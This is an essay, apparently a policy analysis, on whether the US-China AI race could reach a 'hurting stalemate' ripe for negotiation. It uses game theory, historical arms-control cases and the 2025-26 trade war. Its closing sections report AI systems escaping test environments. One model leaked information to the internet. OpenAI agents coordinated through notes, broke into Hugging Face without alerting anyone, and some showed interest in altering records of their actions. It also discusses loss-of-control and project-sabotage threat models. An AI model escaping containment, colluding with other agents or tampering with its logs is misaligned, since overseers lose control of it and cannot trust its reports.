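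Chicken alone therefore does not produce cooperation. It gives each side a reason to convince the other that it will never stop, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the oncoming driver can see it. If both do this, they crash. Suppose that each side values the four outcomes, from best to worst, at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and cannot tell what the other will do. If each races half the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy, and both race, the worst outcome, one time in four. Zartman saw this danger and admitted that the ripe moment becomes "the godchild of brinkmanship", because his theory requires a conflict to get worse before it ripens.

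A first concession is less dangerous in Chicken than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that concedes alone still does better than it would in a full race. Both sides also need some reason to expect reciprocity, such as repeated dealings in which each can observe cheating and respond to it. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma too, so a shift to Chicken helps but is not strictly necessary.

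### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how beliefs about winning, danger and the rival's good faith combine. The numbers are arbitrary and the formulas are not Zartman's. Each government compares two expected values:

Racing = pV − c − qL

Agreeing = kA + (1 − k)B

Here p is the chance the government thinks it has of winning the race, V is the value of winning, and a loser gets 0. c is what the government gives up to race, q is the chance of a disaster that harms both sides, and L is the loss each would suffer from it. k is the chance that the rival complies with an agreement, which is worth A if the rival complies and B if it cheats.

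If V = 100, c = 10, q = 0.1 and L = 300, racing is worth 70 − 10 − 30 = 30 to a government that puts its chance of winning at 0.7, and 50 − 10 − 30 = 10 to one that puts it at 0.5. If k = 0.6, A = 40 and B = −30, agreeing is worth 24 − 12 = 12 to either government. The less confident government would rather agree, but the more confident one would rather race, so they do not reach an agreement. Any one of three changes would make both prefer to agree.

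| Situation | Racing, more confident side | Racing, less confident side | Agreeing | Who prefers to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 10 | 12 | Only the less confident side |
| The higher p falls from 0.7 to 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 12 | Both |
| q rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 | −20 | 12 | Both |
| k rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 30 | 10 | 33 | Both |

The fall in p corresponds to stalemate. At the start, the two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.2, so at least one government is too optimistic. The confident government changes its preference when its estimate drops below 0.52. The rise in q corresponds to pain, in this case the fear of a future disaster. A large enough rise in the current cost c would have the same effect. The rise in k corresponds to the way out, or more exactly to requitement.

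Zartman requires both a stalemate and a way out, whereas in this example a single change is enough. That is closer to Pruitt's readiness theory, which allows trade-offs, but the trade-offs have limits. If each government is certain the other will break the agreement (k = 0), agreeing is worth −30, and both would still rather race even if p were 0.5 and q were 0.2.

Changing c adds the benefits of racing to the model. If racing earned a government 20 during the race instead of costing it 10, c would be −20, and racing would be worth 40 even to the less confident side, more than the 33 that agreeing is worth when k is 0.9. These earnings favour racing only if an agreement would take them away, so limits that left most commercial AI alone would face less resistance than a general halt.

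The calculation also keeps B fixed when q rises, which may be wrong for AI. A side that concedes in a war can usually expect the fighting to stop, but a country that stops building dangerous AI remains exposed to an accident caused by a rival that continues. Suppose B consists entirely of this risk, so it equals −qL, which is −30 at the start. When q doubles, B falls to −60, agreeing is worth 0, and the confident side becomes indifferent.

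On this assumption, more shared danger would never turn the race into a game of chicken. Stopping alone and racing would carry the same risk of disaster, but only racing would offer a chance of winning, so racing would remain the better choice as long as pV is greater than c. The danger could give both governments a reason to want a joint agreement without giving either a reason to stop first. Chicken could still arise if a two-country race were much more dangerous than one country's programme, for example because both took shortcuts to get ahead.

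### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to give them up. *The Path to AI Arms Control* describes how a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, proposed an international authority that alone would own atomic weapons. The United States would share its nuclear secrets and transfer its bombs to the authority, and no country would build such weapons or make the material for them. President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations to negotiate the plan. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, flatly rejected it, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb three years later.

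The elements of ripeness were missing. Soviet leaders had good reason to think they could end the American monopoly, since they had begun a crash programme to do so. The race had not yet hurt either country much. The Soviet Union would also have had to abandon its programme, relying on a promise from a rival that already had the bomb. In the illustration's terms, p was high and k was low.

The essay instead argues that such plans fail because they require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. It maintains that no great power has ever given up a new technology when it feared that a competitor might use the technology to threaten its survival. If that is right, the plan would have failed at any time. Later history gives this view some support, because the two countries never put their weapons under international ownership, even after decades in which neither could win a nuclear war.

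The Baruch Plan's terms were also lopsided, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. Theories based on timing, sovereignty and the terms of the deal all predict that the plan would fail, so its failure cannot show which theory is right. Scientists and officials were already warning of an arms race that could end in a disastrous war, so the failure does show that a shared fear of catastrophe was not enough on its own to produce an agreement.

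### The missile crisis and the agreements of 1963

By October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, neither country could expect to survive a nuclear war unharmed. According to *The Path to AI Arms Control*, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. The United States still had more nuclear weapons, but it could not win without unbearable losses. A rivalry in technology can therefore reach a stalemate even when the two sides are unequal, if the leader cannot use its lead to win.

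The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of chicken, since war was the worst outcome for both sides and each wanted the other to back down. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, withdrew the missiles. President John F. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He kept the second concession secret so that the settlement would not look like an exchange. The American concessions suggest that it was one, although some accounts treat it as a Soviet retreat before a stronger opponent.

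In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, important messages had taken hours to get through. In August they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty with Britain, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed underground tests to continue.

Ripeness theory accounts for the timing fairly well. The two leaders had just stepped back from what Zartman called the precipice. They had also exchanged concessions, so each had some evidence that the other would reciprocate. The hotline suited a game of chicken because it helped both sides avoid a collision without requiring either to give up any weapons.

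But negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, four years before the crisis. They had been stuck on how many inspections would be needed to detect underground tests, and the treaty avoided the problem by leaving those tests out. This supports explaining the treaty by its terms more than by its timing. Kissinger's essay gives another reason for the treaty, which was to protect people from radioactive fallout. Fallout from the arms race was already harming both populations, and each government could reduce it without losing the ability to test.

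The essay also claims that the superpowers found shared interests before mutual destruction was assured, while each was still doing everything it could to gain superiority. If so, they signed the test ban without accepting a stalemate in the arms race. That counts against the claim that ripeness is necessary, at least for limited agreements. A defender of the theory could reply that the danger of accidental war was a separate problem, on which both sides had reached a stalemate. This reply is reasonable, but would be more convincing if the defender had separated the two problems before knowing how each turned out.

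The agreements of 1963 did not stop the arms race. At their peaks, the two arsenals contained more than 60,000 weapons. The superpowers first limited missile launchers and missile defences in 1972, after Washington had recognised that its superiority was over. The theory would suggest this order, in which rivals first take easy steps against a shared danger and limit the competition itself only after neither side can hope to win it. However, the wait for better means of verification may explain part of the delay, since, according to Kissinger's essay, constraints emerged where each side could check what the other was doing.

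### The tariff and rare-earth confrontation, 2025–26

The trade war of 2025 is a closer test because it involved the same two countries and leaders as the current rivalry over AI. Both countries used economic weapons instead of military ones. A particularly strong one was China's control over rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Hindustan Times' *A timeline of Trump and Xi's journey from tariff war* (2026) records the main moves. The American tariff rates below exclude duties imposed before February 2025.

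| Date | US tariffs on Chinese goods | Chinese measures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 10% | Tariffs on US energy and cars, curbs on exports of five metals |
| March 2025 | 20% | Tariffs of 10–15% on US farm goods |
| April 2025 | 145% | Tariffs of 125%, curbs on rare-earth exports |
| May 2025, Geneva talks | 30% | Tariffs of 10% |
| October 2025, Busan truce | 20% | Pause on the newest rare-earth controls |
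| February 2026, Supreme Court ruling | 10%, temporary and worldwide | |
| July 2026 | 12.5%, on China and other partners | |

By April 2025 both governments had raised tariffs so high that a further increase would have made little difference, because few goods could still be sold at a profit. On 22 April the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the trade war "unsustainable", and an unnamed source told reporters that the White House would consider lowering tariffs. Other officials quickly retracted this, as Asialink's *The US and China need to talk* recounts. Zartman and de Soto told mediators to look for trial balloons that are then denied, and this was very close to one. Asialink thought that such a situation would normally be ripe for negotiation, but that the two sides seemed unable or unwilling to talk.

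Beijing showed fewer signs of feeling a stalemate. TIME's *Why Trump Will Blink First on China* argued that Chinese leaders believed time was on their side, because they expected economic pain to cause political trouble for Trump sooner than for Xi. Yet within three weeks of Bessent's remark, the two governments met in Geneva and agreed to a 90-day pause, in which each cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points. Either China's leaders felt more pain than they showed, or talks began when only one side felt a stalemate. The equal cuts are at least clear evidence of requitement.

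The confrontation resumed in October 2025, when China widened its controls on rare earths. Trump announced a further 100 per cent tariff and export controls on critical software, and threatened to restrict Boeing parts. RAND's *Testing Self-Reliance* (2025) had warned in June that escalation through export controls could cause narrower but deeper pain on both sides, in industries such as Chinese aviation and American electric vehicles. On 30 October the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce.

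Under the agreement, Washington cut the tariff it had imposed over fentanyl from 20 to 10 per cent. It also suspended a draft rule that would have extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. Beijing suspended its latest rare-earth controls and resumed buying soybeans, and both sides paused new port fees, according to *The U.S.-China Superpower Stalemate* (2026) by FDD, a think tank that favours a firm line on China.

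Both sides still had their economic weapons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. A year later, in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the China scholar Bonnie Glaser described China's extension of its pause on export controls as a suspension of measures aimed at the United States. China kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users.

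The sequence looks like a hurting stalemate. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* says that Trump changed course when escalation led China to retaliate rather than capitulate. The analysis describes each country as vulnerable to the other because the United States depends on Chinese minerals and drug ingredients, and China depends on American software, aircraft parts and machinery. Either leader could hurt the other, but doing so would invite retaliation.

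The concessions on both sides fit an uneven stalemate, which the theory allows, better than the alternative explanation that China won the exchange outright. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Beijing's export controls helped pressure Washington to back down. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, so the United States could not quickly replace that supply. But China also lowered its tariffs and suspended controls, and RAND noted that China's domestic economy was relatively weak when the shock came.

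The more serious difficulty is that the two governments may have wanted a pause more than a settlement. Brookings considers it most likely that each is buying time to reduce its dependence on the other. FDD reaches a similar conclusion, and reports that during the truce Washington approved an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan and China ordered its refiners not to comply with US sanctions. RAND found that American pressure had convinced China's leaders that they were right to pursue self-reliance, which suggests that the pressure hardened their position even though they were willing to talk. In Zartman's terms, the truce is a minimal formula between parties who each hope to break the stalemate later. He would expect it to be fragile, and might not count the talks as serious negotiations.

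American domestic politics explains some of the later calm. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, which reduced the pressure on China without any concession from Beijing. News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) reports that the Democrats won the midterm elections in November after campaigning partly on the cost of living, which tariffs had made worse. Personal diplomacy probably mattered too. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to preserve its relationship with Trump because divisions within his administration were producing new export controls.

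The truce lasted its full year, but the two governments have extended it only briefly. On 23 September 2026 Bessent announced that it would run until 10 January 2027 instead of ending on 10 November. He told Fox News that the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). At the same time, officials separately discussed a dialogue on AI. A few days later China published a framework under which each country would ease tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. Both governments still had to publish the product lists and complete their legal procedures before the cuts could begin, according to Financial Express' *US, China agree to lower tariffs on $60 billion in goods* (2026). China formally extended its side of the truce on 9 November.

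On 24 November Beijing extended its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. The next day the Trump administration proposed a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. China's commerce ministry called for a return to dialogue and reserved the right to respond. After more than a year, mutual pain had kept tariffs far below their peak but had not led the two sides to settle the issues behind them.

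The trade war shows that two governments can reach something like a hurting stalemate within months, without fighting. But tariffs and mineral controls resemble war in ways that a race to build AI does not. Each side could see the other's moves, companies felt the cost almost immediately, and either government could reverse a measure by announcement. The tariffs also did not bring either country closer to an advantage that might make the other's retaliation irrelevant. The truce has not stopped competition over AI. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's use of advanced AI chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures but extended its suspension of mineral controls the following week.

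## Whether Washington and Beijing believe they can win

A hurting stalemate over AI would require both governments to give up hope of a decisive lead. In public, American officials usually talk as if the race can be won. Xi Jinping talks about AI in different terms, so Beijing's beliefs are harder to establish.

### American talk of winning

President Trump describes AI as a contest that somebody will win. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, he said the United States was leading China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help deal with AI's risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Two months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called the United States the "world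 leader in superintelligence" and promised to block any "globalist regulation" of it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

Bessent sounds more anxious. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September, as reported in The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He has also ruled out a pause on the grounds that China would not join it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. His fear of losing does not necessarily mean he expects to win, but he clearly thinks one side could pull away from the other, so he does not think the race is deadlocked.

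The White House's AI plan is called "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". On this view, extra effort still changes the result, as it would not in a stalemate.

Much of this talk was meant for Americans. Trump was answering calls for a slowdown, and The Straits Times thought Bessent's warning was aimed at people who object to data centres near their homes. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued against emergency legislation by saying the country would "lose the race to China". Politicians with these aims would stress the race whatever they privately thought of America's chances of winning.

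The administration's actions are firmer evidence. When Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an alert system for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November his government tightened chip restrictions days before the next summit, despite some risk to the trade truce. At that summit the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said afterwards that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American labs had to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

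In May, Bessent also told CNBC that he did not think there would be any discussions with China about AI if China were ahead, and that he expected to put "U.S. values" into the resulting practices and "roll those out to the world". The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported the comments. Ripeness theory predicts that a government will negotiate once its advantage has stopped working, but Bessent described a government that talks because it has an advantage and hopes to use it to set the rules.

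### What Beijing says and does

Xi presents AI as a shared project. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo performance by one country (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). He objected to putting one country's security above others' and offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

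These offers suit a country in second place, since common rules would bind the leading country most and free models attract users. They are weak evidence of whether Xi expects China to catch up, because either a confident or a worried government could have given that speech.

In October China's Communist Party and cabinet promised breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies and a larger supply of computing power, in guidelines described in The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. They also warned officials against "swarm-like" rushes into new sectors and threatened to hold them accountable for major losses. The guidelines look like preparation for a long contest. They fit a belief that China can overtake the United States, but they would also make sense for a government that only wanted to stop depending on American suppliers.

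Chinese commentators are blunter, though none of them speaks for the government. Sheng wrote in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (2025) that both countries think control of AI will reshape the global order, and that whoever misses the opportunity will lose its competitive dominance. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit. Gao's stated aim is to prevent an American victory, which is easier than winning. If China wanted only this, it could accept a draw, but an American government determined to stay ahead could not.

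China's apparent reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips may be the clearest sign of its confidence. The H200 is a second-tier chip, but it is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Washington lets Chinese companies buy under licence. Bessent said in November that they had ordered few of them while China built up its own chip industry. Beijing has more reason to pass up better chips if it expects its own to become good enough.

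There are other explanations. Chinese leaders may fear that Washington will cut off the supply once their companies rely on it, and those companies can rent computing power abroad. Bessent drew the opposite conclusion from the same orders, that China's chips were "probably many years behind".

### How large the gap is

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, the Miami Herald reported, although he dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up quickly. In October Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Late in the year 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group concerned about AI risk, reported that China's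 best models scored about as well on dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier.

The gap in chips is much wider. Estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, published in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, put the American share of new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026 at about 72 per cent and China's at less than 10 per cent. The American share rose from 60–63 per cent a year in 2022–24 to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but its chips were less powerful on average. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States now has roughly sixteen times as much AI computing power as China.

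These figures have limits. The chip estimates appear to count hardware by the country that receives it, which leaves out what Chinese companies rent overseas. Test scores cover only models that outsiders can use, so they leave out American labs' unreleased ones. A lag in months doesn't measure the difference in ability, because the same six months will cover a larger difference if AI improves faster next year.

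Observers disagree even more about whether the American lead is shrinking or growing. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the American developer Anthropic urged tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by copying American models without permission. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it would benefit from the controls. The same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI claimed that its new model, Kimi K3, was comparable to the best American ones. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, disputed this claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, citing a joint American and British government assessment. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, argues that the American lead is widening. It cites a Reuters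 report that stricter controls on chips and copying slowed Chinese progress within weeks, though that is too short a period to settle whether the lead is widening.

### Why a narrow gap encourages both sides

VOA reported that McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. He was talking about Beijing, but a narrow gap can also encourage Washington, because American leaders can see that they are still ahead and that a little more effort might keep them there. Chinese leaders can see that they are only months behind. If the gap were ten years, Beijing might give up on closing it and look for ways to limit what Washington did with its lead.

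Measurements of the American lead are too rough to correct either side's optimism. Suppose the lead is six months today. If it shrinks by one month every quarter, China catches up in eighteen months, and if it grows at that rate, it doubles in the same time. After the first quarter, the lead would be five months in one case and seven in the other. That difference is smaller than the spread of estimates made in 2026, which range from three months to nearly seven, so each government could go on believing the forecast it preferred for some time. This is how two rivals' estimates of their own chances can add up to more than one, as in the earlier payoff illustration.

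Both sides can also find grounds for confidence in the gap in chips. An American official can conclude that China has kept up only with American help and will fall behind without it. 80,000 Hours makes roughly this argument, noting that Chinese developers depend on American chips. A Chinese official can reply that the country's companies have come this close with very little computing power and will do better once Chinese factories make good chips.

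Washington can also still tighten its controls, and Beijing can still build up its chip industry. Zartman and de Soto looked for failed escalation when judging ripeness, but it is too early to tell whether most of the escalation these governments are counting on will fail.

Parity would not by itself change any of this. It means only that the two countries' abilities are roughly equal at one moment. Two runners who are side by side 100 metres from the finish are at parity, but they are not deadlocked and have no reason to slow down.

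### Whether the race has a finishing line

The argument that AI cannot produce a stalemate assumes that such a line exists. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people can. The first country to build it would gain a decisive lead, which turns the contest "from a stalemate into a sprint". Both governments may race even if they know the technology is unsafe, because a catastrophe would harm both but a victory would benefit only one. The essay calls this situation the "suicide region".

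If leaders believe this, it is hard to see when the conflict could ripen. Until someone builds such a system, each government can hope to be first. Afterwards the winner has no need to negotiate, and the loser has nothing to bargain with. A government that thought it was about to lose would have a strong reason to seek a deal, but its rival would have little reason to agree. The conflict could ripen if both came to think that the first such system would escape everyone's control, because building it first would then not be a victory. Trump does not seem to expect a loss of control, since he said in September that the critics of AI were warning about "things that won't happen".

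Several replies reject the idea that a lead in AI could be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 RAND collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other. An attacker could not rehearse destroying an entire nuclear arsenal under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, random movements and systems cut off from any network. Even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade China or the United States.

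Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion, but a winner might still dominate its rival economically or politically. Ripeness also depends less on whether he is right than on whether leaders agree with him. Bessent evidently doesn't, as he has said that American military defences would not matter if China pulled ahead.

Another reply is that a lead in AI does not last, because the follower can copy the leader. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on many of another model's answers, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The FBI and two other American agencies said in September that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, possibly with Beijing's knowledge. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that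 make it work, let anyone in either country use and adapt it.

If every American advance reaches China within about six months, a lead is decisive only if the United States can do something irreversible with it in that time. This should make American leaders doubt that they can win permanently. So far they have treated copying as something they can stop, which gives them another way to escalate. Successful copying gives Beijing reason to expect to keep up. Copying could produce a stalemate if efforts to stop it kept failing, but neither government has publicly reached that conclusion.

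The race may also have no end. AI could keep improving for decades without either country winning decisively, and "winning" would then only mean being ahead for the moment. Two governments that accepted this would have less reason to take desperate risks, but they might simply settle into permanent competition. Nobody yet knows whether the race has an end. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, considers a long period of such ambiguity more dangerous than the arrival of AGI, because governments have to guess at each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race might give them a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same volume, because speed already makes developers cut corners on safety. Even if Kreps is right, both governments could keep hoping to win until they reached that understanding.

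The two countries may also be running different races. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* puts the United States ahead in large models that can carry out tasks by themselves, and China ahead in physical AI, which includes robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that limits on what Chinese industry can obtain and Beijing's priorities have together pushed developers toward other kinds of progress. Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* argues that Chinese companies can close the gap in the use of AI by making their models cheap and freely available, without building the best one.

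This makes a crisis less likely, but it does not make a stalemate more likely. If Washington measures success by who has the best model, and Beijing by how many factories and countries use Chinese models, both can think they are winning. Neither would have much reason to negotiate, at least until one of them changed its measure. American officials who believe the AI race has a finishing line would also take little comfort in a Chinese lead in robots, or in their own lead if they thought China might close it.

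### The threat to disable a rival's project

One well-known proposal implies that a deadlock already exists, however large the gap is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that no great power would let another gain a decisive lead in AI, because it could sabotage the other's project first. The saboteur might begin by secretly interfering with the training of a model, then move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and presented it both as a description of the present and as a plan for keeping the peace.

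If each government becomes more likely to attack as its rival gets closer to winning, neither Washington nor Beijing can win by building AI faster. This would meet one condition for a stalemate, that neither side can win, even though the race has a finishing line. The threat of attack works only if each side can recognise a dangerous project in time, stop it, and convince the other that it would risk war to do so.

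All three conditions are doubtful. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection about arms control, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A government would therefore struggle to tell a bid for dominance from a commercial product. The defender can also hide its facilities, protect them or spread the work across several sites. If copies of a model already exist elsewhere, destroying one data centre achieves little. A threat to bomb sites in a country with nuclear weapons is hard to believe. A small act of sabotage is easier to carry out but may only delay the project.

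Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if their beliefs are wrong. A government might attack if it mistakenly thought its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it. Secret attacks are also hard to deter, because the victim cannot threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. The Lowy Institute essay argues that deterrence fails altogether, since each side has a reason to launch an unfinished system before the other can act. MAIM might therefore produce a surprise attack or a faster race as easily as a deadlock.

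Neither government has given more than a little public sign that it thinks it is in this position. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins would make no sense if he expected China to disable any American project that came close to winning. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, whereas under MAIM a growing lead would invite attack.

On the Chinese side, Gao's promise to prevent any country from dominating comes closest to such a threat, but he speaks for a think tank and did not mention sabotage. He based the promise on China's own progress in AI and its control of rare earths, which he said would deny the United States "any chance of achieving AI for evil purposes". Bessent had already warned in June that the United States would retaliate against attempts to "weaponise supply chains" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting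 ahead, Bessent says*). Both governments know that they can hurt each other's industries, but neither has publicly concluded that the other could stop it from building advanced AI.

Either government may have secret plans for sabotage. But a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, so plans that stay secret would not create the deadlock that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. The two governments could have exchanged warnings in private, but if so, the warnings have not yet stopped either from trying to build faster.

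## What the competition costs each side, and whether leaders feel it

A government can suffer from a rivalry while still expecting to win, so whether the competition hurts each side has to be assessed separately from whether each side thinks it can win. In a war, leaders usually know what is causing their losses. When an AI system causes harm, however, they can blame a careless developer, a hostile rival, or the competition that made everyone hurry. Leaders who blame the developer will want to regulate that company, while those who blame the rival will want better AI than the rival has. Harm gives the two governments a reason to negotiate limits on the race only if both attribute it to the race itself. This requirement is an inference from Zartman's definition, in which the deadlock itself must be painful.

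### What each side already pays

Private companies put up most of the American money and expect to earn it back, so the race takes little from the government's other spending priorities. People who live near data centres complain, but Bessent responded by warning of a Chinese victory, which treats their trouble as something to accept in order to win. Chinese leaders have complained about waste, and in their October guidelines they blamed it on officials who rush into new sectors.

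The rivalry causes direct losses through export controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American controls had cost chip companies such as Nvidia, ASML and Samsung hundreds of billions of dollars. The figure is imprecise, and Triolo is a critic of the controls. ASML is Dutch and Samsung is South Korean, so part of the cost falls on countries that did not choose the policy. American officials know that the controls cost American companies sales, but have kept tightening them.

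Governments talk about cyberattacks more than any other cost of the competition. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found thirteen servers in Hong Kong that Chinese operators were using for an espionage campaign. The operators used Anthropic's Claude Code and a Chinese model, DeepSeek, to rework their attacks and write phishing pages. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked companies in Taiwan, but had not gone beyond reconnaissance in the United States.

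The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned the same month that AI could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported in mid-September that the number of known software flaws had reached record levels since then, but attacks had not risen in proportion. Governments still mostly feared what AI might do. The Hong Kong campaign used one American and one Chinese model, but an American official could easily see it as a case of Chinese spying, which is much older than the AI race.

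### The reaction to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model had found a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used media library, and had escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the internet. Anthropic gave a limited version to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase so they could repair their defences, but none of the companies it named was Chinese.

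The American government responded by preparing for attacks and restricting foreign access. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale and urged the banks to prepare (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign customer. Anthropic switched both models off until it reached an arrangement with the administration. On 29 July Trump told reporters that he had to be careful about restricting AI companies because too much restriction could leave the United States in second place.

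Beijing took longer to react, or at least to show it. In April the Chinese technology press treated Mythos with slightly grudging esteem, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. By August Chinese officials feared that someone could use such models as a weapon against China, and asked why Anthropic was refusing China access for ordinary purposes, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. They were drawing up possible sanctions in case Washington acted against Chinese developers, but they also wanted a "win-win" approach to the AI talks that both governments expected before the September summit.

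In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made the fear public in an official journal. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability, and wrote that some countries could now threaten China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. Mythos was only one item on his list of six AI risks. The first was the danger to the Communist Party's political security from rumours and hostile propaganda, and another was American control of technology. A day later China's internet regulator published a new version of its non-binding AI safety framework, which identifies loss of control as a core risk.

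Chen's article is good evidence that a senior Chinese official expects harm from advanced AI. It is weaker evidence that he thinks competing causes that harm, since the models he feared were American and he complained in the same article about export controls. A government that fears American models has as much reason to build its own Mythos as to talk. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, had already told a closed meeting of the German parliament that companies such as Alibaba appeared close to building one, according to Investor.bg's *Китай може би вече разработва свой Mythos*.

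### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on government websites

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a clearer case of lost control, because nobody had ordered it. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, on a test made from real software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents escaped their isolated test environments, left notes for one another and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to VOA. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that none of the agents alerted a human, and that METR, a research group that investigated the incident, found that at least a fifth had shown interest in altering the records of their actions.

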